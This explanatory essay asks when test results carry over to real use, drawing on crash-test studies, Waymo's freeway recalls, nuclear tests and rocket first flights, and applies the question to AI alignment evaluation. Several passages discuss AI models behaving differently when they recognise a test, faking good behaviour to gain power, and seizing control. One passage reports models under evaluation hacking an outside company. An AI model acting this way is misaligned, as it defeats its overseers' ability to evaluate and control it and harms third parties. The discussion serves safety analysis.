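# Testing in advance and getting it right on the first try: when test results carry over to real use

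## What it means to be able to test in advance

Engineers and regulators commonly distinguish safety problems they can test in advance from those they have to get right on the first try. A carmaker can crash-test a new model before selling it, but a team that sends a probe to another planet gets only one attempt at landing it. The distinction affects how much to trust a clean test record, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now disagree about it.

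The difference between the two cases can't simply be whether anyone ran tests, because the probe team tests too. It shakes the vehicle, heats and cools it, fires the engines on a stand, and runs the landing software repeatedly in simulation. By launch day it may well have more test data than the carmaker. Both teams have evidence from the past, and for both, the event they care about hasn't happened yet.

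In August 2025, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong proposed that "you can test in advance" when the differences between the test environment and the high-stakes environment are unimportant. The comment was on *The Problem*, an essay about AI as an extinction threat posted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

The *test environment* is the set of conditions under which people try out a system before they rely on it. The *deployment environment* is the set of conditions of real use, in which a failure has its full consequences. A test result *carries over*, or generalises, if it also holds in deployment. A *relevant difference* is a difference between the two environments that can change whether the system fails. People can test a system in advance to the extent that the two environments are free of relevant differences.

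The commenter's first example is crash-testing a new car. The cars on the road are essentially copies of the ones crashed in the test, though probably not identical in every part. A staged crash also differs somewhat from a real one, but people still reasonably treat the results as strong evidence about safety on the road.

A satellite is harder to test in advance. Its makers can put every component in a vacuum chamber, but the chamber still has gravity, and space also has several kinds of radiation. A part may break after two years, or the software may hit an unforeseen case after four. The makers could in principle run an exact copy for four years in a vacuum chamber with all the right radiation, but the commenter thinks even that test would be close rather than perfect. Many satellites fail, though many work the first time.

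On this definition, whether something can be tested in advance is a matter of degree and depends on the failure in question. A crash test can be good evidence about broken necks but no evidence about rust in the car's tenth winter. Passing a test also doesn't show whether the remaining differences between the test and real use matter. A component that comes through the vacuum chamber intact tolerates vacuum, but engineers have to use other knowledge to work out whether it also tolerates weightlessness.

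Large differences can be harmless, too. Buck, another commenter on the MIRI essay, pointed out that a machine from America usually works in Australia. The two places differ in countless ways, but few of them matter to a machine. Mains voltage is an exception for machines that plug into a wall. The general point, made later in the exchange, is that it is a weak objection by itself to say that a safety mechanism has to work where some condition X holds but can be tested only where X does not. The objector also has to explain why X would make the mechanism fail.

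### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Using a test result always means inferring from one setting to another. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) separates three claims that people tend to merge: that something works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good experiment can establish that something works somewhere, but a person deciding whether to use it needs to know whether it will work for them.

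Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food supplements and health measures with lessons for mothers on feeding their children. It covered a rural population of about nine million, and malnutrition fell. World Bank evaluators credited between half and three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. Bangladesh then adopted a programme on the same model. According to one charity's assessment, after six years malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as outside them, even though caregivers there had learned part of what was taught and knew more about child care.

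The treatment was the same on paper, but households in Bangladesh were different. Families often gave the project's food to the child and passed the child's usual share to someone else, so the child got no extra food. Men did the shopping, and where a wife lived with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home. The programme was therefore often teaching mothers who did not decide what their children ate.

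The formal version is short. Suppose that for each individual the outcome Y depends on the treatment X according to

Y = a + bX + W,

where a is a baseline, W collects other causes that add their own effects, and b is the strength with which the treatment acts on that individual. A randomised trial gives one group the treatment at level x and the other at level x′, and chance decides who goes where. If all goes well, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals the average of b multiplied by (x − x′). A positive result therefore shows that the treatment really does something to at least some of the people in the study. It leaves open whether the equation holds for anybody else. And b is no constant of nature. It bundles together all the circumstances the treatment needs in order to act, which Cartwright calls support factors, and a different population will usually have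 a different mix of them.

The inference can therefore fail in several ways. The new setting may have a different mechanism. Cartwright found three toasters on sale in Oxford, priced from £41.46 to £158.03, and doubts that they share an internal structure, although all three were designed for the same job. The mechanism may also be the same but lack a support factor. A World Bank blog post on a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie gives an example: smaller classes raised reading scores in a randomised experiment in Tennessee but had no effect in California, because only the Tennessee schools had spare rooms and enough qualified teachers. In other cases, the intervention delivered may no longer count as the one that worked, as with the food in Bangladesh. Finally, most causes act through a chain of steps, and one failed step is enough to prevent the effect.

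Cars and satellites fit this scheme quite well. The tested car and the car in the showroom come off the same production line, which guarantees most of the shared mechanism that Cartwright asks for. A satellite in a vacuum chamber also has the right mechanism, but some of its support factors may be present only where it is tested. For example, gravity may help a hinge swing open in the chamber.

Cartwright and Hardie think overall resemblance between the test setting and the real one is the wrong standard. It is too demanding, since no two settings match in everything, and a list of shared traits is little use without a reason for thinking that those traits matter. Such a reason can also justify applying a result to a very different setting. Galileo measured the action of gravity on balls rolling down inclined planes, and about a century later, in Cartwright's telling, Euler could use the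 same quantity to calculate the flight of cannonballs. A well-supported theory of which features stay the same justified this step, and Galileo's experiments alone could not have supplied that theory.

### How this applies to AI models

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function that uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. A program sets these numbers during *training* by running the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them towards values that give better outputs by some measure the developers have chosen. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks and styles of behaviour. This stage, called post-training, accounts for a growing part of recent improvement, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

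MIRI describes modern AIs as "grown" rather than designed, a point widely accepted beyond MIRI. Engineers write the learning procedure, which then produces machinery they only partly understand. A bridge builder can calculate from the drawings how much load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. AI developers have no comparable drawings, so they rely heavily on testing the model.

*Evaluation* means testing a model systematically. Before release, developers and outside testers give the model questions, tasks and staged situations, and record what it does. Among other things, they check for *alignment*: whether the system has aims and behaviour that its developers and users would endorse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out a procedure in 2025 for acting on the results. If developers find signs of misalignment, they look for an approximate cause, rewind the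 later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until they have failed often enough to change plans. Once the model appears well aligned, they release it and keep monitoring it in use.

All of this depends on test results carrying over to deployment. The most familiar reason they don't is what machine learning researchers call *distribution shift*. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, describes it as a systematic difference between the situations an AI trained on and those it now meets. People also use the term for a gap between testing and use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) distinguishes two forms. The mix of inputs can change, as when a hospital's patients grow older, or the link between inputs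 and outcomes can change, so that the same symptoms come to indicate a different disease. Performance can drop even where nobody expects much of a gap. Image-recognition systems that did well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did worse on new photographs that researchers gathered to test them.

A distribution shift is not always a relevant difference, since the model may handle the new mix as well as the old. But it may not, and that possibility limits what a test result means. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the point with self-driving cars, whose developers specify an "operational design domain", the places, weather, roads and traffic for which they intend the car. A good safety record within that domain does not show that the car is safe outside it. The paper treats these limits as part of the claim itself rather than as a caveat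 to add at the end. This seems right, because a claim that the car is safe is incomplete until it specifies under what conditions.

The relevant conditions include the people taking part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from a study of one version of a model, on a narrow task, with participants who already know AI tools well, may not hold for a newer version, another task or a group of beginners. Testing for alignment is harder still, because testers often want to know what a model would do in high-stakes situations that it has rarely or never faced in use, so they have to simulate them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says the value of such evaluations depends on whether the simulations are realistic enough for a model's behaviour in them to indicate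 its behaviour in similar real situations. A model that recognised a simulation and acted on that knowledge could behave differently in the real situation.

### Reproducing the situation and surviving the failure

The definition in the 2025 comment concerns whether people can run a test that reproduces the situation that matters. Arguments about first tries usually also involve whether the people responsible could survive a failure in real use and learn from it.

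Carmakers can test in realistic conditions and can also correct problems that testing misses. Karnofsky notes that test crashes give a good indication of real ones, and that when something slips through, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents, a recall and a design change. Other products allow only one of the two. A satellite's makers cannot fully reproduce orbit in tests, but if the satellite fails they can study its last signals and build a better one. A parachute manufacturer can repeatedly drop weighted canopies in conditions very close to a real jump, but a jumper whose main and reserve canopies both fail does not get another try.

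Realistic tests can make up for much of the danger of unsurvivable failures, and survivable failures can make up for much of the lack of realistic tests. If a test reproduces the real situation, it will reveal most fatal faults while they are still harmless. If failures are survivable, people can learn from the first months of real use what they could not test beforehand. The hard case is a *critical try*, an attempt made under conditions that people could not reproduce in a test, where they can neither undo a failure nor learn from it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes such a case in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Suppose developers depend on a powerful AI to turn down chances to seize control. The only way to check directly that it will do so is to give it a real chance, and if it does seize control, they cannot start again. The danger of that failure therefore also rules out a realistic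 test.

People could have only one chance to get alignment right and still have evidence from earlier tests. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* describes as common the assumption that people must solve alignment on the first try "without any empirical feedback", but needing to succeed on the first try does not imply a lack of feedback. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Buck quotes in the thread under the MIRI essay, also objects to this inference. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before it.

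The distinction became contested in AI safety because some researchers think the answer to both questions is no for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that developers must align an AI before it is able to kill them and then depend on that alignment in conditions they could never thoroughly test. Others, including Buck, agree that the conditions will differ but doubt that the difference has to be relevant, since developers may be able to study the same dangerous tendencies in weaker systems, see which remedies fail there, and try again.

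## Car safety, where test results carry over

Car crash tests are the usual example of testing in advance. Researchers have checked how well they work by comparing cars' laboratory results with how often drivers later died in the same models on the road. The results mostly carry over, although the effect varies a lot with the kind of crash and vehicle.

### One crash test, step by step

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a privately funded American organisation, rates vehicles in several types of staged crash. In 2012 it added the small-overlap test, which imitates a car's front corner hitting another vehicle, a tree or a utility pole. Engineers put a dummy in the driver's seat and run the car at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*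 (2023). The barrier is five feet tall, according to *Inside the IIHS' Crash Tests* (2013). IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2016) allows the speed to be off by at most 0.6 mph and the overlap by at most one percentage point.

This type of crash is hard on a car because the barrier often misses the frame rail, one of the main structural parts at the front. The force instead goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall between the engine and the cabin. When the test began, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet noted that such a crash often drives the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

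The dummy has the build of an average man. Its instruments take 32 measurements, from the acceleration of the head to the forces along the shins, and engineers sort these into four body regions. The worst result in a region decides that region's rating, so a good score for the neck cannot make up for a bad one for the head. Engineers also measure how far the car's structure has pushed into the cabin.

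The third part of the rating measures how well the belts, airbags and seat controlled the dummy's movement. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024) starts every car at "good" here and adds demerits for faults seen on high-speed film. In one test of a 2012 Volvo S60, the dummy's head pressed briefly into the front airbag and then slid into a gap between it and the side curtain airbag, so the car got one demerit. In a 2012 Lincoln MKZ, the head missed the front airbag entirely, a fault worth two demerits. A car is rated poor on this part if it gets six demerits or a door opens during the crash. The three parts together determine the car's overall rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

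All of this concerns what happens to a driver after the car hits something. The test does not measure how likely the car is to crash.

### Whether ratings predict deaths

Real crashes happen at all speeds and angles, to people of all sizes, so even a precise laboratory test could be a poor guide to them. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared small-overlap test ratings with driver deaths in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers who died by the number involved in frontal crashes that police recorded, then adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die, and drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles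 were 11% less likely. The difference for marginal-rated vehicles was 5%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 12% reduction covers all frontal crashes, including many that the test does not imitate, because the crash records did not identify small-overlap crashes. IIHS expects the benefit in small-overlap crashes alone to be much larger. An earlier IIHS study found that these made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings in an older test. If they also accounted for a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated cars, and the rating made no difference in any other crash, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction (0.12 / 0.25) in deaths from the crashes that the test imitates. This is a rough estimate, since neither assumption is likely to be exactly right.

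The study has other weaknesses. Good ratings became much more common over these years, so a good-rated car may also have been a newer design with other improvements, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the features that earned the rating. Teoh is also IIHS's director of statistical services, so the institute was evaluating its own test.

Similar work on the older moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, produced a larger but less certain estimate. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, compared the drivers in fatal two-vehicle crashes. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the driver of a good-rated vehicle had about 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of a poor-rated one (confidence interval 28% to 91%). Over a wider range of two-vehicle crashes, the estimate fell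 to 34% and was not statistically significant. A larger benefit in head-on crashes would make sense, since they are most like the test, but the estimates are so uncertain that the difference could also be due to chance.

Farmer's simplest measure, deaths per registered vehicle, matched the crash-test ratings least consistently. Good-rated vehicles generally had lower death rates than poor-rated ones, but those in the two middle categories did not always fall in between. Death rates also depend on how much and how carefully people drive, which a barrier test doesn't measure.

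European data show the same pattern. Euro NCAP, the European safety programme for new cars, combines the results of several tests into one star rating. In Swedish records of about 202,000 two-car crashes, the risk of a fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points. The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 22% lower, plus or minus 4 points, a more precise estimate because these injuries are more common than fatal ones alone.

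Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from individual measurements rather than overall ratings. Teoh and Arbelaez (2022), in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, looked at vehicles hit on the left side between 2000 and 2016. Every laboratory measurement they examined tracked the risk of death on the road. The risk was 30% lower for every 10 cm less that the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, moved into the cabin during the test. Better scores went with fewer deaths even though, for most measurements, at least three quarters of the vehicles already scored "good". Cars that keep more space around the driver in the laboratory seem to do the same on the road, which may explain why the ratings carry over.

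### Why the results carry over

Crash test results carry over to real use partly because the crashed car and the cars on sale are near-copies from the same production line. If every car were hand-built to its own plan, crashing one would reveal little about the others.

The materials also behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, so a steel pillar won't bend less because it is in a laboratory. Software can detect a test and change how a car runs, as it did in some diesel cars during emissions tests, but the strength of a car's body does not depend on such software.

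Engineers can also repeat crash tests, and the losses from a failed test are small compared with the harm that testing prevents. A failed test uses up a vehicle, some equipment and some time, but it gives engineers film and measurements that show what went wrong. They can then change the structure and crash another car at the same speed and overlap. Results on the small-overlap test improved in this way. When IIHS began the test, it rated only about 10% of vehicles good and 40% poor, but by 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating.

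When testing misses a fault, the manufacturer can often correct it through a recall. In the United States, the company reports the defect, the number of vehicles affected and a remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It then repairs the vehicles or updates their software. A recall can't help anyone the fault has already injured, but it protects everyone else who drives that model, because faults usually appear in a few vehicles while most of the others are still unharmed.

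Recovery can also improve the tests. Drivers were still dying in cars that did well in the existing IIHS test, so the institute identified a type of real crash that the test had left out and created the small-overlap test to reproduce it in the laboratory.

### What the tests missed

The same history shows that a good result in one crash test can fail to carry over to a slightly different crash. By 2012 virtually all vehicles earned good ratings in the moderate-overlap test. When the overlap was reduced from 40% to 25% of the car's width, nine out of ten vehicles fell short of a good rating. The difference between the two crashes was fairly small, but it was relevant in the previous section's sense because it moved the impact away from the structure that absorbed most of the energy.

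Most manufacturers had also been building cars to "ace" the existing frontal tests, while small-overlap crashes remained a problem, Lund of IIHS said in Automotive Fleet's report on the launch. Farmer found that good ratings went with lower death rates, but the ratings covered fewer kinds of crash than a buyer might have assumed. For its first years, the small-overlap test covered only the driver's side. Gardner Web's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reports that IIHS made equal protection for the front passenger a condition of its top award four years after adding the test to its ratings.

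Results can also fail to carry over to a whole class of vehicle. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) describes work by the economists David Harless and George Hoffer. Careful people may choose safe cars, so Harless and Hoffer compared versions of the same model, which presumably had similar buyers. They used only vehicle lines that had gone through more than one crash test, from model years 1987 to 2001, with ratings from both NHTSA and IIHS.

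For passenger cars, the ratings from both organisations generally matched the death rates. But trucks with the worst possible rating had, on average, lower driver death rates than trucks with the best. Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS part of this result because few vehicle lines had enough tests. The difference between cars and trucks may be because NHTSA's frontal test represents a head-on crash between two vehicles of similar size, while a truck often hits something smaller. The evidence that crash tests worked for cars was not enough to show that they worked for trucks.

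The test is also limited by its use of one size of dummy in one seating position. According to IIHS's rating protocol, readings from the average-sized male dummy are good indicators of injury risk for a person of about that size in the same position, but good readings are not enough to show low risk for drivers who are larger or smaller, or who sit closer to the wheel or further away. This is a main reason for studying the film. If the dummy's head swings outside the cabin, or the steering column moves a long way, a different driver might be hurt even though this dummy's readings were good. The film gives IIHS some idea of the risk to other people, but engineers have to judge that risk without measurements for them.

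### Driverless cars

Engineers can crash-test a driverless taxi's body like any other car's, but much of the taxi's safety comes from software that decides when to brake, give way, change lanes or avoid a road. These decisions depend on other drivers, police officers, roadworks and the weather, and nobody can list every combination in advance. A developer can test the software in simulation, but the simulation contains only situations someone thought to include.

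Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an unusually large record of real use. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. To get the human figure, the company used police crash records from the areas where it operates, gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusted for the many injury crashes that people never report.

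IIHS researchers made their own comparison using a different method. Until 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts that a human driver would ignore, so a simple count would have been unfair to them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of hundreds of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the estimate is based on few miles of driving.

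Earlier studies of the same programme had found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that Waymo has remained as safe while changing its technology and expanding its territory. This is evidence that results carry over, because each year Waymo drove with newer software and on more streets than the year before. But the researchers warn that their figures may not apply to the places where Waymo goes next.

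The company's mileage also leaves out some conditions almost entirely. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a separate estimate. None of the cities in the data gets much snow. The company has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately from serious injuries. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use.

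Waymo has tried to fill some of these gaps with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging about the mistakes people make, but because the simulations were all based on human drivers' crashes, they provide little evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make.

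Several such mistakes turned up in ordinary service. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some had passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The recall for that fault covered 3,791 driving systems (NHTSA letter, 2026). Both problems could occur on types of road the cars already used, but they were too uncommon to be noticeable in a very good average.

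### The freeway case

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "edge cases", meaning rare and awkward situations, are different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering, pointed out that higher speeds make collisions worse and that construction and police activity can also differ there.

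Construction zones caused problems within six months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 driving systems.

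The remedy was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. By June 29, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. Few mechanical recalls could be that quick, because they usually depend on owners bringing in their cars, whereas Waymo owns its whole fleet.

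On November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. The cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

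These events are consistent with the crash figures, because a driver can be much safer than average on city streets and still have a dangerous habit on the freeway. The 271 million miles were a long test of whether Waymo's cars avoid injuring people on surface streets in a handful of mostly warm cities, but they provided little evidence about whether the cars would recognise a line of cones at freeway speed.

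Counting more freeway miles would not have been enough by itself, because the published comparison counts crashes, injuries and airbag deployments. A car that drives through a construction zone without crashing just adds another mile that looks safe. The DMV was worried about the workers and equipment in those zones, and the danger to them would have shown up in a crash count only after a car had hit someone.

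Crash tests are more informative when the cars in a fleet are identical, because one car can stand in for all the rest. That uniformity also allowed seven cars to make the same mistake on May 18. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the mistake is normally limited to that driver, but a fault in shared software is present in every car that runs it, and all of them may meet the conditions that trigger it.

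The sequence also shows that a remedy needs testing as much as the original product does. Waymo had identified a cause, changed the software and put freeway cars back into service, but its cars entered another closure less than five months later. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, even though police can hold back traffic on any stretch of freeway.

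Even so, people could recover from these failures. Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, the company could take its cars off the freeways at once, and the regulator could keep them off. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban as a firmer response than earlier ones. Waymo has continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the software can be tested in real traffic while a person can still take over. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

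## Getting it right on the first try

When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the company could take them off the freeway, change the software and try again. In a critical try, people can't recover from a failure and learn from it, whether or not they could rehearse beforehand. Critical tries are most worrying when nobody can rehearse them properly.

Yudkowsky uses the phrase to mean the first time someone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a century which ideas about alignment were sound, but a failure would leave nobody to retry. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, agrees that such a moment may come, but points out that the phrase by itself covers far more than dangerous AI.

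An action is a critical try with respect to an assumption if it relies on that assumption and being wrong would be disastrous. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and if they were wrong, they would die without a chance to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Calling something a critical try therefore tells us little unless we also name the assumption and ask how likely it is to be false. A company that releases an AI may be assuming that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which is an assumption about its abilities, or that it could but would choose not to, which is an assumption about its motives.

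If a failure must never happen, people have to avoid it on every attempt, not just the first. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 attempts without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The first attempt stands out mainly because people usually know least when they make it.

A failure can be unrecoverable but unlikely. Carlsmith imagines a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake. But on the existing evidence, this is extremely unlikely, so the lack of a second chance is a poor reason to cancel the experiment.

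Now suppose the evidence were less clear and the experimenters put the risk at 10%. Going ahead would be reckless, but their skill might still not affect the outcome. If the volcano is insensitive to that kind of disturbance, the experiment is safe however they do it, but they don't know that. Carlsmith thinks some decisions about AI could be like this. Developers may be unsure whether a model is faking good behaviour to gain power later, when in fact their kind of training does not produce such models. Going ahead would still be an unacceptable gamble, given what they knew.

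People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. Carlsmith argues that people generally manage this by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one to teach them what they need. They can also learn from failures that fall short of the final disaster, for example by catching an AI in a failed attempt to take over. Much of the fear about AI therefore depends on the claim that no safer setting is similar enough to the real one.

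### Four kinds of attempt

Two questions sort these cases. Can people reproduce the important conditions in a test, and can they recover if the real attempt fails?

| | People can recover from a failure | People cannot recover from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| People can reproduce the conditions in a test | A new car model, which engineers can crash-test and the maker can recall | A parachute jump, for the jumper: the maker can drop the same canopy many times with a dummy |
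| People cannot reproduce the conditions in a test | The first flight of a rocket without a crew: engineers can study the failure and build another | Relying on a powerful AI not to seize control once it has a real chance to |

Only the bottom right cell lacks both protections. The volcano experiment arguably belongs there too, since nobody can test it on another supervolcano first, but it is safe because people know enough about eruptions to rule out the danger. An attempt in this cell is hard when people also have a serious reason to think it might fail.

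Which cell a case belongs in can depend on whose failure it is. When a parachute fails, the manufacturer can inspect it and change the design, but that doesn't help the jumper. With most technologies, somebody survives the failure and learns from it, which is partly how the failed first attempts of a few people have made later ones safer. An AI takeover would be different because everyone, like the jumper, would be unable to benefit from a corrected design.

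### The first nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, produced two designs and fully tested only one. The other, a gun-type bomb, fired one piece of uranium into another. The team trusted this mechanism enough to use the bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without first exploding a complete one.

The plutonium bomb was more delicate. Its explosives had to squeeze a plutonium core evenly, and a single badly timed detonator could spoil the implosion. The team tested the implosion mechanism many times, and fired a version with another material in place of the plutonium to see whether the explosives compressed it enough. In July 1945 the team exploded a complete device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Both designs worked on their first full attempt, after a great deal of work on their components.

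Trinity was also a critical try because of a risk unrelated to the detonators. Physicists had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe had calculated that it would not. Carlsmith suggests imagining that Bethe had been less certain. Building the bomb better could not have reduced the risk of ignition, because that risk depended on the physics of air.

A later calculation about fusion did go wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The bomb produced 15 megatons, more than twice the prediction.

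The designers had misjudged the fuel. About 40% of its lithium was lithium-6, which they expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do nothing. But when the explosion's very fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced tritium as well, and the extra tritium fed the fusion. This relevant difference would have been hard to discover in a laboratory, because in the early 1950s such conditions existed almost nowhere except inside an exploding nuclear device.

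Bravo was a test, but it had the consequences of real use for the people downwind. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, puts the number of overexposed island residents at about 665. Fallout also reached American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles from the site. The people of Rongelap, one of the worst affected atolls, returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because of concern about lingering radiation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017). The bomb's designers could recover from their mistake, and quickly turned the design into a weapon, but the islanders had no comparable way to recover.

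Kunkle and Ristvet think fallout would have contaminated the islands even if the lithium had not raised Bravo's yield above the prediction. They compare Bravo with Union, a later explosion of about 7 megatons in the same series, whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles across within ten minutes. Bravo's cloud was similar. At the midnight briefing before Bravo, the commanders had discussed Rongelap and concluded that, with the forecast winds, it was too far away for fallout to reach. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, this mistake did more harm than the one about the lithium. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which had designed the bomb, so the account isn't disinterested, but the comparison rests on measurements of both clouds.

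The purpose of the test made the nearby fallout worse. The scientists wanted detailed measurements of how the device worked, so they placed it on a reef instead of a barge in deep water. The explosion threw up large particles of coral, which land sooner and closer to the site than finer debris.

One precaution did work. The task force protected equipment against the most probable yield but protected people against the largest yield it thought possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for an explosion even larger than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths. Ogle could do this without knowing about lithium-7, as long as he recognised that the prediction could be badly wrong.

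Learning from Bravo improved the task force's later forecasts, but not reliably. In April the task force raised its estimate for Union from 3–4 megatons to 5–10, and Union produced 6.9. But it underestimated Yankee, another device in the series, as it had Bravo a few weeks earlier, expecting 9.5 megatons and getting about 13.5.

Tests of AI can also do harm outside the laboratory. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI technology.

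### Maiden flights

Rockets provide better data on how often first attempts succeed in general, because a handful of bombs is too small a sample. Engineers can fire a rocket's engines on a stand and shake its parts, but the only way to test the whole vehicle in a flight to orbit is to fly it.

In *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, the space-data company Slingshot counted failures in the early flights of new rockets since 2010. It found that 45% of first flights failed (18 of 40), compared with 27% of second flights (7 of 26) and 6% of third flights (1 of 18). Two of 13 fourth flights failed, and none of 12 fifth flights did.

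Some of this improvement may come from weak designs dropping out after a failure, leaving better ones to make the later flights. The results for individual rockets help to check this. Of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight, 13 had flown again by the time of the count, and 8 of those second flights succeeded. Rockets whose first flight succeeded did better, with 11 successes in 13 second flights, though the numbers are small.

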